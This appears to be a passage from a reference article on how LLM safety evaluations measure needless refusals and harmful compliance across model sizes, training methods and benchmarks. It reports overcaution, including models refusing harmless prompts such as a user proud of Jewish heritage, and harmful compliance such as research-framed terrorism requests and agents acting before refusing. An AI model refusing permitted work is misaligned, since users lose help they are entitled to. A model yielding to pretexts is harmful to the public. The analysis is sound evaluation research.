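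The rate of needless refusals also depends on the test set. Llama 3 8B refused only 6 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts in Microsoft's comparison, but one in nine harmless prompts on OR-Bench. Al Hasan and Biswas report a rate of 4.22% for it on XSTest, which is probably too low. Their XSTest rates all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 450, which suggests that they divided by the total number of prompts instead of the number of safe or unsafe ones. If so, Llama 3 8B refused 19 of the 250 safe prompts, or 7.6%. The same correction raises the DeepSeek 7B model's harmful compliance rate from 12.44% to 28%, close to its OR-Bench result.

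Needless refusals were also more common for prompts about some groups than others. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Their figures for individual models give little support to this, since only Airavata was clearly more likely to answer harmfully when a prompt attacked people with mental disabilities than when it attacked any other group.

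### Model size within a family

Al Hasan and Biswas argue that both error rates vary less across generations and sizes within a model family than they do between families, and that post-training therefore matters more than scale. Their statistical test, which compares variation between families with variation within them, does not address size. The reported result for needless refusals can be reproduced from the ToxiGen rates of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each: Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 and Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

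The test is also inconclusive about differences between generations, since the p-values of 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers both miss the usual 5% level. Llama was not especially stable either. The paper describes a rise in needless refusals from 6.62% for Llama 2 to 8.61% for Llama 3.1, but the rate for Llama 3, released between them, was 17.08%. Over three generations of 7B Qwen models, the harmful compliance rate on OR-Bench fell from 4.30% to 0.33% and then to 0.16%.

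The audit does include models of different sizes from three families. These are their OR-Bench rates.

| Family | Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.1, 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| | 3.3, 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| | 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| | 72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
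| | 32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |

In each family, the smallest model refused the most harmless prompts. This fits Meta's finding that its 8B model had a worse balance of errors than its 70B model. The relationship between model size and harmful answers differed between families. The larger DeepSeek model gave about half as many harmful answers as the smaller one, the larger Llama model gave about nine times as many, and all three Qwen models gave almost none.

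The Llama models differ in version as well as size, and Meta may have deliberately made Llama 3.3 less cautious. Llama 3.3 70B was also the judge for these results, so it labelled its own answers. The DeepSeek comparison is somewhat cleaner because both distilled models were trained on R1's reasoning, although the 7B one started from a model specialised in mathematics. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite trend between the 1.5B and 7B models of the same series.

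The better evidence that training matters comes from models of equal size. Qwen2.5 7B gave about 1 harmful answer to the OR-Bench prompts, while DeepSeek's 7B distillation, built on a closely related Qwen model, gave about 195. Disagreement between judges is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but it matters much more for rates near zero, such as those of the Llama 8B models. The manual check of 50 disagreements has another flaw, because the paper says they came from XSTest but also reports that the two judges agreed perfectly on that test.

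### Reasoning before refusing

Developers can also try to reduce needless refusals without allowing more harmful answers. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether it helps to ask a finished chat model to reason about a request before answering. The paper measured how often five models answered the safe prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Answered directly | Answered after reasoning |
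|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | 48% | 54% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 52% | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 93% |

The models answered at most 2% of the harmful XSTest prompts with either method. Reasoning increased the share of safe prompts that the models answered, by 16 percentage points for the larger Gemma model and 6 for the smaller one. A larger model may reason better about whether a request is dangerous, but this comparison covers only one pair of models and 250 prompts.

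Si and colleagues then trained the habit into 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each model learned from 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests. For the harmful requests, the desired output was a short explanation $r$ of why the request is unsafe, followed by a standard refusal $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{safety}} \log \pi_\theta(r, y\mid x)\; - \sum_{\text{ordinary}} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

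This training differs from standard SFT only in adding an explanation to the safety examples. The comparison models were trained on the same requests, with refusals but no explanations. Because the ordinary examples contain no explanations, the trained model still answers everyday questions directly.

Even a large model can become overcautious. The Llama 2 70B base model refused 36% of the safe XSTest prompts after learning from 200 refusals without explanations. With explanations written by GPT-4, it refused only 4%, and the share of harmful prompts it answered did not change.

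Training on explanations written by GPT-4 reduced needless refusals more than training on explanations written by the base models. GPT-4's explanations may also be safer for a smaller model. On one set of malicious requests, Gemma 2 9B answered 7% after training without explanations, 10% after training with its own explanations and 3% after training with GPT-4's. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, but a developer of a small model has good reason to get the explanations from a stronger one, as Shi and colleagues did for EASE.

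### Training on reasons without the apology

Training on the standard apology may cause needless refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the safe answers from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safe answers.

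The table shows the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that two of the models refused and the percentage of malicious instructions that they answered. A partial refusal of a safe prompt counts as a refusal.

| Safe answers in training | Llama 3.1 8B, safe refused | Llama 3.1 8B, malicious answered | Mistral 7B, safe refused | Mistral 7B, malicious answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 61 | 2 | 51 | 0 |
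| Statement only | 52 | 2 | 44 | 1 |
| Reason only | 29 | 6 | 25 | 6 |
| Reason that names the requested action | 20 | 5 | 17 | 8 |

Removing the statement halved the needless refusals. Naming the requested action reduced them further. For a request to make counterfeit money, for example, an answer that says counterfeiting is illegal led to fewer needless refusals than one that says "this kind of behavior" is illegal. Moving the statement to the end of the answer also reduced them, though less than removing it did.

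Kim and Kim attribute the effect to repeating the same apology. If it follows every request that mentions shooting or blowing something up, the model can learn to apologise whenever it sees those words. A reason has to fit the request, so the model must pay more attention to what the user wants. Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on both apologies and reasons. When trained on reasons alone, it explained how to blow up the balloon but still refused to explain how to blow up a house.

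The improvement came with more harmful answers from Mistral, which answered none of the malicious instructions after the standard training but 8% after training on the most specific reasons. This is a poor trade-off if the answers are dangerous and most users have no trouble with needless refusals. However, the method did not make the models easier to jailbreak. Averaged over four tests, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against Llama trained on reasons only and 21% against Llama trained on statements and reasons. For Mistral, the rates were 15% and 16%.

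Lu and colleagues concluded that safe answers in the training data do not cause needless refusals. Kim and Kim tested this more directly by changing the structure of the answers while keeping the prompts and the reasons almost the same. They found that the wording of those answers can matter a great deal.

Kim and Kim report the same trend in additional experiments with other model sizes. The apology seems to be a problem beyond 7B to 9B models, although not every size may benefit equally. The two studies of needless refusals also complicate Meta's explanation that smaller models are worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from borderline ones. Llama 2 70B refused 36% of the safe XSTest prompts after training on bare refusals, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 20% after training on specific reasons. The studies used different training data, judges and generations of Llama, so the comparison is rough,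 but it suggests that developers should check the wording of their safety examples before blaming a small model's size.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Until recently, most public rankings of safety covered only one kind of error. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate at which a model answers harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It gives more weight to refusals. If the index is an ordinary weighted average, the score is

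$$S = wR + (1-w)C, \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $R$ is the share of harmful requests refused, $C$ is the share of harmless requests answered and $w$ is the weight on refusals.

Of the three invented models from the beginning of this reference, model A refused 95% of harmful prompts and answered 60% of harmless ones, while model B refused 90% and answered 97%. With $w$ at two thirds, A's combined score is 83.3 and B's is 92.3. A would score higher than B only if $w$, the weight on refusing harmful prompts, exceeded about 0.88.

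Model C gave as few harmful answers as Model B and answered as many harmless prompts, but it refused only 60% of the harmful prompts and answered another 30% with nonsense. Its score is 72.3 unless the graders count nonsense as a refusal. A weak small model could therefore rank below a larger one that gives just as many harmful answers, the reverse of what happens with attack success rates.

Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally, without separate safety classifiers. It tests closed models through their developers' services, where filters may block some requests before the model answers. A difference in results between an open-weight model and a closed one may therefore come from the filters rather than the models' training.

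The index combines five tests, including versions of OR-Bench and FORTRESS and a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes the original FORTRESS as more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt. The pairs make it harder for a model to do well by refusing any prompt that contains alarming words. If a model refuses both a request for help with a poisoning and a harmless question about the same poison, the second refusal counts against it.

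Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It left out subjects where the right answer depends on judgement, such as bias and manipulation. This makes the labels easier to defend, but a model may behave differently on the omitted subjects, and many needless refusals occur on disputed subjects. For example, Llama 3 8B refused an OR-Bench request for help with a website for debate and free speech.

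Artificial Analysis also compares models' safety scores with their general ability. Neither this comparison nor Wang and colleagues' correlation between ability and resistance to direct requests can isolate the effect of size.

### Warnings followed by the harmful content

A model can also give a warning and then provide the harmful content. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. The organisation tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on requests for help with terrorism. Graders assessed nearly 2,500 answers, each to a single prompt with no jailbreak and no follow-up.

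The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned about the request and then supplied the content. A tester who checked only the opening words could have counted these warnings as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 72%.

The models complied 17% of the time when the prompt expressed an intention to cause harm, and 42% of the time when it presented the same request as research. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so refusals that depend on the stated purpose offer little protection.

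The pilot does not measure how often the models needlessly refuse genuine researchers. A model that refused every prompt would have had a perfect result, even though one that gave a researcher safe general information might have been more useful. Adding harmless prompts on the same subjects, like those in FORTRESS, would help to distinguish good judgement from blanket refusal.

The averages also include two open-weight models from which other people had deliberately removed the safety training. These two models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If all 27 models contributed the same number of answers, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of the time. The overall rates combine models ranging from 7 billion parameters to large flagships, so they don't show the effect of size.

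A model that can use tools to carry out a task, called an agent, may act before it refuses. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports a test by the evaluation company Arena, which gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests drawn from real conversations. Each model received every request five times in an environment cut off from the internet. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

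MiniMax's model complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have refused some requests much more consistently than others. Testing each request only once would have missed many of the requests it complied with, but extrapolating from the average compliance rate would have overstated their number.

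The models complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool and 2.1% of the time when they began with text. A model that is about to refuse will naturally begin with text, so this difference does not prove that writing first makes a model safer. In 29.5% of cases, the models refused only after taking at least one action. Checking only the final message would have missed those actions.
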